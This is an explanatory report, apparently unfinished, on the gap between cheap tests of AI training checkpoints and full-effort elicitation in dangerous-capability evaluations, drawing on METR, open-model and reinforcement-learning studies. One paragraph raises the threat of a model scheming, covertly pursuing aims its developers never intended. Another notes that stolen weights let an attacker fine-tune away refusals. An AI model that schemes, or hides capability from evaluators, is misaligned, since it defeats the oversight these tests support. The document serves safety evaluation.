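# How much capability cheap tests of AI training checkpoints leave undiscovered

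## What can a test of a training checkpoint miss?

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance an AI model can deliver, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which developers run to learn whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, or the test may have been poor. Developers meet this problem most often while a model is still in training, when they can usually run only quick tests. A slower, more expensive effort on the same model might reveal much more capability.

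### Checkpoints and cheap tests

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Throughout these stages, the developer saves copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), called checkpoints.

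A pretraining run can last for months, so a developer who tests only the finished model may have a dangerous one for some time without knowing it. Testing checkpoints during the run could reveal the danger sooner. A thorough test would put every checkpoint through complete post-training and then have experts examine it, which takes money and weeks of skilled labour. Often this isn't possible, because the data and recipe for the final post-training do not exist yet. Developers are left with cheap elicitation, meaning prompts or a short fine-tune that a team can repeat on every checkpoint.

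Testing a base model as an agent is awkward. Agent tests, such as repairing a software project over dozens of steps, rely on a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Scaffolds are designed for models that follow instructions and write commands in a fixed format, which base models often garble. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, found no established way to run such tests on base models. A developer could fine-tune each checkpoint first, but they point out that this adds cost and changes the model under test. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and presents the task as a log of thoughts, commands and outputs for the base model to continue. They copy in the first three steps from a post-trained model's log, and supply a short hint if the base model repeats itself or submits its work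 before editing anything.

Small choices in such a set-up can greatly affect the score. Qin and colleagues ran the base version of Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The same model solved 4% of the tasks per attempt when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when the log mixed ordinary headings with tagged commands. A tester who used only JSON would have measured about an eighth of the success rate the model reached with the other format.

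Repeated attempts make another large difference. Testers measure it with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, it solves that task at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly with k even when p is small. On the full set of 500 bugs, Qin and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 7% and a pass@8 of 24% for an older base model, Qwen3-30B, but it never solved the same task in all eight runs. The relevant number depends on the threat. Pass@8 or pass@1000 matters for an attacker who can freely check each result by running an exploit against a copy of the target, but not for someone who gets a single try in a real laboratory.

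### Putting a number on the gap

The elicitation gap is the score from full-effort elicitation minus the score from low-effort elicitation, on the same weights and tasks. Full effort means complete post-training, sustained expert work, or both.

In an invented example, a developer prompts a checkpoint and it scores 20% on a set of hacking tasks. The developer then puts the same weights through complete post-training, experts work on the result for a month, and the score rises to 45%. The gap is 25 percentage points, and the first score is 20/45, or 44%, of the reachable score. The gap can also be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. The odds of success rise from 0.25 to 0.82 and the log-odds from −1.39 to −0.20, so the gap is 1.19.

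These measures can rank the same gaps differently, as two more invented cases show:

| Cheap score | Full-effort score | Gap in points | Share already found | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 25 | 44% | 1.19 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 20% | 1.65 |
| 70% | 95% | 25 | 74% | 2.10 |

In percentage points, the gap in the middle case looks trivial, even though the model succeeds five times as often as the cheap test suggested. The share already found reflects that difference, but it doesn't show whether the final score is high enough to be a concern, and on a multiple-choice test it counts lucky guesses as capability. Log-odds treat the two ends of the scale alike, which helps when a score is close to 0% or 100%. However, they are undefined at exactly 0%, a common score on hard dangerous-capability tests.

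### Training compute as a unit

None of this lets anyone compare a gap on hacking tasks with a gap on chemistry questions. For that, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique in question.
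2. Measure it again with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that training would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If models in the invented example need six times as much training compute to reach 45% under cheap prompting, the gap is equivalent to a sixfold increase in training compute.

The survey used other researchers' published results, which often gave only a lower bound on a technique's gain, meaning the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20-fold. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains of more than 5-fold, while the fine-tuning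 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. That cost figure excludes human labour and predates the large reinforcement-learning runs of later models, so it is a poor guide to what full post-training costs now.

A single factor also makes a gain seem more general than it is. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early recipe for post-training on human preferences, was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute more than 3,900-fold for following instructions and more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks. They found no gain on many others, whereas more pretraining compute would have slightly improved performance on nearly all of them.

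Developers have also used a related unit, effective compute, to decide when a model needs new tests. It is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a run with twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The adjustment requires a measure of performance, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on compute limits in regulation, finds no agreement on which measure to use, at what point in a model's life to take it, or what prompting to allow. This is a serious omission for the elicitation gap, because a checkpoint's effective compute depends on how well it is prompted if the measure is a benchmark, but not if it is test loss (the error in predicting unseen text).

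Multiplying algorithmic gains by compute is also unreliable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that an innovation might save a factor of two in a tiny model and ten in a huge one, so a single number cannot describe its effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. They also multiplied the separate gains from a series of improvements and got 21.7, but measured a gain of 7.9 when they applied the improvements together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats their work as conclusive evidence that the simple formula "capability equals algorithms times compute" has the wrong form.

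Those experiments tested pretraining algorithms in models with under 30 million parameters, so they don't measure elicitation, but the same doubts apply to it. Davidson and colleagues remark that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps bigger models more, and that nobody knew how much several techniques would help when combined. The gain from a technique on this year's model may well differ from the gain measured on last year's.

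Developers have felt the lack of a good unit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one so assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. It counted the latter in calendar time because the company had no metric for their effect. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy; *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.)

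### Ability that is hidden, and ability that isn't there yet

Suppose a checkpoint scores 20% in March and the released model scores 60% in September. The checkpoint may already have had some of the missing ability, but the March prompts failed to bring it out. Post-training may have added some. Pretraining also continued after March, so the released model was built from different weights. These explanations are easy to confuse, but strictly speaking, only the ability that the checkpoint already had was undiscovered.

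*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the term "accessible support" to explain what it means for a model to have an ability that it doesn't show. Accessible support is the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Making a behaviour in that set more likely is elicitation, while enlarging the set is creation. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost any string of text some probability above zero, so strictly speaking every base model can already write every answer.

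Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. If the base model produces response y with probability p₀(y), the reward is R(y) and β sets the strength of the penalty, then the optimal trained model produces y with probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Training of this sort therefore multiplies the odds that the base model already had. Suppose a base model writes a correct solution once in 200 attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.5%, but its pass@100 is already 39%. Training that multiplies the odds by 199 raises pass@1 a hundredfold, to 50%, even though the base model could already produce every one of those solutions. Such training can't make a response likely if the base model's probability of producing it is effectively zero.

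Long tasks are harder to classify. If a base model gets each step of a twenty-step job right half the time, it finishes the job about once in a million attempts. If post-training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it finishes 36% of the time. It is unclear whether the base model already had the ability, because it could do every step, but no practical number of attempts would have shown it finishing the job. Li and Liu place such cases near the border of accessible support and count crossing that border as discovery. More generally, researchers disagree about how much of post-training's effect is discovery and how much is drawing out abilities that were already accessible.

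Real scores show both patterns. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B solved 49% of the bugs in one attempt, while its base model solved 34% in one attempt and 56% in eight. This is consistent with post-training mostly making an existing ability reliable. But the base model of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 59% in eight attempts, while the post-trained model solved 74% in one, so making the base model's eight-attempt performance reliable can't fully explain the gain. The base models used the special log format and the borrowed opening steps, while the post-trained models used the ordinary scaffold, so Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

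Later pretraining can also add ability that a checkpoint did not have when it was tested. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through nine checkpoints. Its pass@1 on the same bugs rose from 10% at the end of the second stage of pretraining to 27% at the end of the third. In the third stage, the developers first added agent-like logs to the training data and lengthened the text that the model could take in. At the earlier checkpoint, 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid, so trouble with the format does not explain the low score. The 10% may have been an accurate measure of that checkpoint, but it was out of date one stage later.

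All of this matters to a risk assessor, because a thief can post-train a stolen checkpoint, its developer will post-train it, and pretraining continues until the next test. Continued pretraining is one reason safety frameworks set their alarms some distance below the capability level considered dangerous. The elicitation gap includes what post-training adds as well as what was there before, because full effort includes post-training, but not what later pretraining adds, because both scores must come from the same weights.

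### Whose full effort?

Another month of work or a better scaffold will usually raise a checkpoint's score a little more, so the gap between its test score and its score under full effort is not a definite number until someone specifies who is making the effort.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) provides such a reference actor. It defines elicitation as finding the score that represents the capabilities likely to be accessible with an amount of post-training enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Enhancement covers fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation when the model runs. The paper acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. It rejects the rule of putting in more effort, adjusted for quality, than any threat actor would,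 as probably too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

The size of the gap can depend heavily on which actor is considered. In the invented example, a lone hobbyist might have got the checkpoint to 25% and a state laboratory to 60%, which would make the gap 5 points or 40. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. They also differ in their access to the model. Someone with stolen weights can fine-tune away its refusals, which isn't possible through a chat window alone. Actors' methods also improve after the test. Google DeepMind cites work in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, and warns that such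 a technique, discovered after release, could show that a model was released with too few safeguards.

Developers therefore need to do more than name the actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this criterion for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models. It lost marks because the developer's framework did not specify those resources or how much compute would go into fine-tuning.

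For some risks, testers have no outside actor to copy. When the risk is that a model might itself scheme, covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended, the model's full capabilities matter. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which developers must either elicit performance close to the ceiling of the system's capabilities or know how to extrapolate from the observed score to that ceiling. It also says that the science of doing either is young, and that stronger elicitation makes tests significantly slower and more expensive.

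## How much does full post-training add to the same base model?

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a direct comparison of the pretrained GPT-4 base model with two post-trained versions that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had probably built on a different base model.

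The test consisted of 195 tasks in 12 families. An agent might have to repair a broken server, build a small web service, train an image classifier or answer a hard science question using a browser. METR picked tasks it expected to have an informative level of difficulty for current agents, and it had used none of them to develop its own agents. Question answering, estimation and similar reasoning tasks carried about 60% of the weight and hacking only 2%, so the test mostly measured general competence.

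At first, each model worked in a simple scaffold that let it run shell commands and Python code. The base model also got an example of agent behaviour in its prompt. METR then tried to improve the June 2023 release's performance by switching to OpenAI's built-in format for calling tools and adding tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. Finally, METR added a reward model, a second copy of GPT-4 that it had trained on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and the reward model picked one.

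In the same simple scaffold, the base model solved 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30±6% (ranges are 95% confidence intervals). With all of METR's additions, that release solved 38±6%. OpenAI's post-training therefore accounts for 25 of the 33 points gained, and the 8-point gain from METR's additions was not statistically significant. The base model's score was 13% of the best score, and the two differ by 2.45 in log-odds.

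Short runs don't explain the base model's low score. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and success rates had levelled off by then. But this only shows the effect of making a single run longer. METR didn't report how many tasks the base model would have solved at least once in, say, a hundred runs.

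The prompting is a more serious worry. METR spent only a day or two on the base model and thought better results were probably possible, and those would shrink the gap. Qin and colleagues later got an eightfold difference from a newer base model just by changing the format of the log, so the effect could be large. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the gap, because METR included some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at some of their tasks.

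METR may also have understated the gap. OpenAI may have optimised GPT-4 more for ordinary work than for the skills that matter in threat models, which would make those skills easier to improve. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, without access to the weights, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It took its results as tentative evidence that a competently post-trained model is hard to improve dramatically, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

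### The gain in units of training compute

METR noted that post-training had improved the score by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues make such comparisons systematically, using a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Their analysis of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked reasoning for the model to imitate, illustrates the four steps with real models.

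Google trained its PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 62-billion model scored higher with chain-of-thought prompts than with ordinary ones. The 540-billion model with ordinary prompts fell short of that higher score, despite using about 9 times as much training compute (540 divided by 62). The gain from chain-of-thought prompts was therefore equivalent to at least a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

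Gains in the survey ranged from 1 (no improvement) to more than 3,900 for InstructGPT. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation despite having a translation tool. Giving GPT-3 models a few solved examples was worth about a twofold increase in compute on two benchmarks and more than 26-fold on another. The one-time compute needed to set up a technique ranged from none to about 10% of the original training compute, and some techniques multiplied the compute needed to run the model by 100 or 200.

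Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts need no training, so a tester can use them on every checkpoint. A technique widens the elicitation gap only if the cheap test leaves it out, so adding up the gains in the survey would not give a reliable estimate of what the test misses.

The unit also stops working where the gap is widest. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds because a bare language model can't perform the tasks at all, and METR's result comes close to this case. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, but this ratio doesn't show that OpenAI's post-training was worth a tenfold increase in compute, because METR compared two post-trained models. A proper estimate would need to show how much larger a *base* model must be before it solves 30% of the tasks with simple prompting. *Forecasting future gains due to post training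 enhancements* later tried to extrapolate such gains, but concluded that the data were insufficient and gave priority to direct experiments on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.

### Open models from 2026

When a developer publishes both the base and the post-trained weights, anyone can repeat METR's comparison. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested six base models on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and gave three of them the same supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of bugs that each version fixed in one attempt.

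| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Full post-trained release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0 | – | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | – | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | – | 80.6 |

The zeros are very weak evidence about the models' coding ability. The base models of the strongest and weakest releases got the same score, which Yu and colleagues attribute to trouble operating the scaffold. They suspect that the Qwen base model did better because it was more familiar with agent-style text. When they gave base models the log of a successful agent up to the step that fixed the bug, the best model completed the fix in 84% of cases within 32 attempts. An overloaded server can also produce a false zero. One model scored 0% in such a test under those conditions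 and 35% on a clean rerun.

Supervised fine-tuning recovered between 73% and 88% of the full release's score, leaving a gap of 7 to 10 points. This is encouraging for testing checkpoints with a fine-tune, but this fine-tune was long. It used 16.8 billion tokens, about 670 times the upper end of Davidson and colleagues' estimate for WebGPT, an early model that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a browser. Three models are also a small sample, and the release scores come from several developers with different scaffolds.

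Those scaffolds affect the scores of both the base model and the release. For Qwen3.5-35B, the gap between the two is 49 points in Yu and colleagues' figures. In Qin and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, it was only 15 points, because the base model scored higher and the release scored much lower. Any single gap quoted for this model therefore depends partly on the choice of scaffold.

A second set of measurements, from *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), covers repeated attempts. The researchers wrote a light harness for base models, made up of a plain-text prompt that describes each tool as a Python function and asks for calls in JSON, and a program that converts the reply into actions. The harness contained no solved examples. They tried it on three benchmarks: BFCL, which tests tool calls over several turns; WebShop, which requires the agent to find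 and buy an exactly matching product in a simulated shop; and ACEBench, which consists mostly of shorter tool-calling problems. The figures are averages over eight models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families.

| Benchmark and metric | Base, no harness | Base, light harness | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, pass@1 | 5.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| BFCL, pass@32 | 15.2% | 49.1% | 61.9% |
| WebShop, pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.7% | 27.2% |
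| WebShop, pass@32 | 39.5% | 49.2% | 51.8% |
| ACEBench, pass@1 | 44.2% | 42.6% | 76.2% |
| ACEBench, pass@32 | 89.2% | 87.7% | 87.4% |

In a single attempt, the post-trained models beat the base models in the harness by 27, 18 and 34 points. In log-odds these gaps are similar, between 1.2 and 1.5, while OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 added 2.1 on METR's tasks. With 32 attempts the gap falls to 13 points on BFCL and nearly disappears on the others. These figures probably understate what full post-training adds, because Oh and colleagues switched off the post-trained models' optional reasoning mode, which improved results in a separate check. They switched it off because they counted attempts rather than tokens.

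All of these comparisons treat post-training as one block and use the final base model rather than an earlier checkpoint. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models, two OLMo models and one Apertus model, whose developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training, so the effect of each stage could be measured separately. The stages don't all add capability. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the last stage, which aligns the model with a written charter, changed most benchmark scores by only a few points. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also rose sharply during the alignment stages, so a tester who ran only the finished model on dangerous tasks could mistake refusals for a lack of capability.

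### Does reinforcement learning reveal ability or create it?

If a base model nearly matches its post-trained version when it gets 32 attempts, post-training may mostly have made the model more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against the known solution or runs tests on the code. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions given this training but no supervised fine-tuning.

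The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Coding and visual problems showed the same pattern, though the starting models in those comparisons already followed instructions. In the team's own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26% to 43%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

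Pass@256 can fall even when training lets a model solve new problems, if the model also loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Yu and colleagues describe another 2025 study, by Wu and colleagues, that found this pattern. Yue and colleagues therefore looked at individual problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and found that the base model also solved nearly all the problems the trained model solved. They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found it was about as high as for the more probable of the base model's own solutions. This second check is weak evidence because it used only two problems.

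The exception was distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts.

Critics have challenged both the metric and the training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter metric that requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. Lucky guesses could inflate the score of a base model that gets hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 they checked. Guessing is even less plausible in coding, where a program must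 pass all of its tests, and the base models overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning there too.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a mechanism for the stall. Common algorithms sample a group of answers to each problem and score every answer against the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

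If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then also 0, so in ordinary training the model learns nothing from problems it can't solve.

Their remedy is to find those problems by sampling 256 answers, show the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resume reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than before training, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that post-training can take a model past its earlier limit with very little outside help. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who had already said that a teacher can do this. At least three of the five starting models were already post-trained, so the result is less direct evidence about base models.

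Another reply is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would surpass the base model, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve.

The evidence for agents conflicts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent could interact with its environment. Their trained agent's lead over the base model widened as attempts increased. They argue that some tasks require combinations of steps that the base model can't put together however often it tries. Oh and colleagues found instead that base models overtook their post-trained versions in most settings by 128 attempts. On WebShop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved 88% of the tasks at least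 once in 128 attempts. The post-trained version solved 56% at least once, including 26% that it solved every time.

Both could be right, because Zhai and Shao limit their claim to tasks that need such combinations, whereas Oh and colleagues chose benchmarks of basic agent skills on which base models had a reasonable chance. Oh and colleagues' results also show that a poor interface can easily make post-training seem to create abilities the base model already had. Six of their eight base models failed every BFCL task in all 32 attempts without the harness, but solved between 6% and 87% of the tasks at least once with it.

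On balance, this evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on short problems with checkable answers brings out abilities the base model already has, rather than adding new ones. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise calls the base model's limits "largely unbreached". It is still unclear whether the same is true for long agent tasks.

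### Can a base model's pass@k serve as a ceiling?

If reinforcement learning only brings out ability the base model already has, a tester could run a base checkpoint a few hundred times on each task and take the share of tasks it solves at least once as an upper limit on what such training could deliver. That limit would have been well above the actual results in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If reinforcement learning creates new ability, that share is only a lower bound on what training could deliver.

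Oh and colleagues' scores for individual models allow a rough check of whether a base model's pass@32 is a ceiling on the post-trained model's pass@1. The ceiling held in 18 of 24 cases (eight models on three benchmarks) when the base model ran in the light harness, but in only 13 without it. All six exceptions with the harness involved the smallest models, which have about 3 or 4 billion parameters. The ceiling also applies only to a single attempt by the post-trained model. An attacker who can retry gets more from that model too, since its average pass@32 on BFCL was 62%, against 49% for the base model.

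On longer tasks the method can fail completely. Yu and colleagues report that base models' pass@k on complete software tasks typically stays at zero even for very large k. A tester who treated that zero as a ceiling for the DeepSeek-V4-Pro base model would have predicted that post-training could not make it fix any bugs, but the released model fixes 81% of them.

Even on short tasks, and even if training creates no new capability, a score of zero is only limited evidence that a checkpoint will still fail after training. Suppose a checkpoint has a 1% chance of solving a task on each try. It will fail 128 tries in a row 28% of the time. Training that multiplies its odds of success by 199, the factor in the earlier example from Li and Liu's argument, would raise its success rate to 67%. The number of attempts a tester needs depends on how success grows with repeated sampling, which differs between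 tasks.

People who post-train a model also have no reason to use only reinforcement learning. A developer can add demonstrations by human experts, and someone with stolen weights can fine-tune them on solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that only the latter method extended the range of problems a model could solve. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations improved it about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, for about 2.5% of the cost of the original training.

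## How does the gap change as a training run proceeds?

A developer who has fully post-trained one checkpoint will want to use the result to estimate what later checkpoints can do. If post-training added 25 points to the June checkpoint's prompted score, the team might prompt the July checkpoint and add 25 points to its score. This works only if the gap stays roughly constant during training or changes predictably. METR's GPT-4 study covered a single finished base model, so it can't show whether either is true. The useful evidence comes from much smaller open models.

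### Learning that prompts don't show

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned eight pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The checkpoints ranged from step 1,000 to the final one. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on four tasks: summarising articles, writing a question to fit an answer, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases. These small fine-tunes each used 6,000 examples and three epochs (passes through the data). They also fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow general instructions, and tested the results on standard multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks. Every test prompt included four solved examples, both before and after tuning.

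The tasks fell into two groups. On the first, the model's prompted score rose early in pretraining, and fine-tuning added little at any checkpoint. On the second, the prompted score stayed flat for the whole run, so a tester using only prompts would have concluded that the model was learning nothing about these tasks. After fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones. The fine-tuning data was the same each time, so the improvement must have come from pretraining.

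The table shows the average number of points that fine-tuning added, on a 0-to-100 scale that combines accuracy with a measure of how much the model's text overlaps with a reference text.

| Pretraining step | Tasks where prompting showed progress | Tasks where prompting showed none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 424,000 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
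| 592,000 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 738,000 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Final | −0.5 | 29.0 |

On the second group, a team that measured the gap at step 18,000 and reused it later would have allowed for only half of what fine-tuning could reveal. A measurement at step 342,000, less than halfway through the run, would have held up well. (Sun and Dredze also write that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning than later ones, but their own averages show the reverse until step 505,000.)

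The effect on single tasks could be large. At the final checkpoint, the prompted model judged whether one sentence follows from another with 33% accuracy, the same as guessing among three answers. Fine-tuning raised this to 79%. The 33% came from a generous scoring method that compared the probabilities the model gave to the three permitted answers. When the untuned model had to write its answer freely, it scored zero.

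Fine-tuning also hid abilities. Models tuned on a classification task, where the answer is a label, scored on average 61% lower than untuned models on tasks that required writing text. A short fine-tune can therefore produce a false negative if its examples don't resemble the dangerous task, so the plain prompted test is worth running as well.

The table shows that the difference between two cheap elicitation methods can grow fivefold during a training run. Because both methods are cheap, it doesn't show what full post-training would have added. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints and used the results to predict when an ability would emerge.

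### Unfinished learning-rate schedules

A checkpoint from the middle of a run also lacks the improvement that a finished model gets from lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise the rate quickly to a peak and then lower it to between zero and a tenth of that peak by the end of pretraining. Lowering it lets the weights settle, which improves the model's predictions.

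Under the common cosine schedule, if the rate falls to zero and the short warm-up is ignored, the rate at step t of a T-step run is

peak rate × ½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

A quarter of the way through, the rate is still 85% of its peak.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how much such checkpoints differ from finished models. They pretrained some models on 20 or 40 billion tokens with a complete schedule, and took checkpoints at the same token counts from a run planned for 160 billion. They then fine-tuned all of these models in the same way, for one epoch on 100,000 examples, and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The first column of scores is the average on six multiple-choice benchmarks before fine-tuning, and all figures are percentages.

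| Model | Before fine-tuning | Level 1, pass@1 | Level 1, pass@16 | Level 2, pass@1 | Level 2, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

Before fine-tuning, each checkpoint was within 0.4 points of its fully trained counterpart. After fine-tuning, the 40-billion checkpoint solved about half as many Level 1 problems as its counterpart when given 16 attempts at each. It also did worse than the 20-billion checkpoint from the same run on both pass@16 measures, although its score before fine-tuning was three points higher. A team that relied on the fine-tuned scores might have thought the model was losing mathematical ability. The pass@1 scores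 are all below 4%, so small differences between them mean little.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the missing part of the training schedule, and warn against treating a mid-run checkpoint as a stand-in for a smaller finished model. But they didn't test this explanation separately, and later work makes it less certain. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, some with the usual learning rate decay and some with a constant rate to the end, then fine-tuned each one, searching for its best fine-tuning learning rate. In all six comparisons, the constant-rate model scored 0.1 to 2.1 points below the best decayed model before fine-tuning and 0.3 to 1.4 points above it afterwards.

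The cleanest comparison is between two 8-billion-parameter models that had the same pretraining at a constant learning rate. They differed only in mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on more carefully chosen data, when one model's learning rate fell to zero and the other's stayed constant. Letting the rate fall raised the average score by 2.1 points before fine-tuning but lowered the average by 2.5 points on the tests used after fine-tuning.

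Yano and colleagues explain this through sharpness, a measure of how steeply a model's error curves upwards as its weights move away from their current values. Decay left models two to three times as sharp, and fine-tuning can more easily damage what a sharper model has learned. Sharper models also tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but that figure comes from only a handful of models.

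In both papers, an unfinished schedule lowers the score on a direct test, but the results after fine-tuning conflict. Some of the conflict may come from the separate search for each model's best fine-tuning rate, and some from the tasks. The models in *EvoLM* could barely do the mathematics, whereas Yano and colleagues mostly tested general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following. If Yano and colleagues are right, a gap measured while the learning rate is high would be larger than the finished model's gap, but the results in *EvoLM* suggest it would be smaller.

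Someone who steals a mid-run checkpoint could also finish the learning-rate schedule. Some developers already keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only briefly at the end, so this final phase need not take long. A risk assessor should allow for this extra training, even though it falls outside the elicitation gap, because it takes little compute compared with the run that produced the checkpoint.

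### The same short fine-tune at successive milestones

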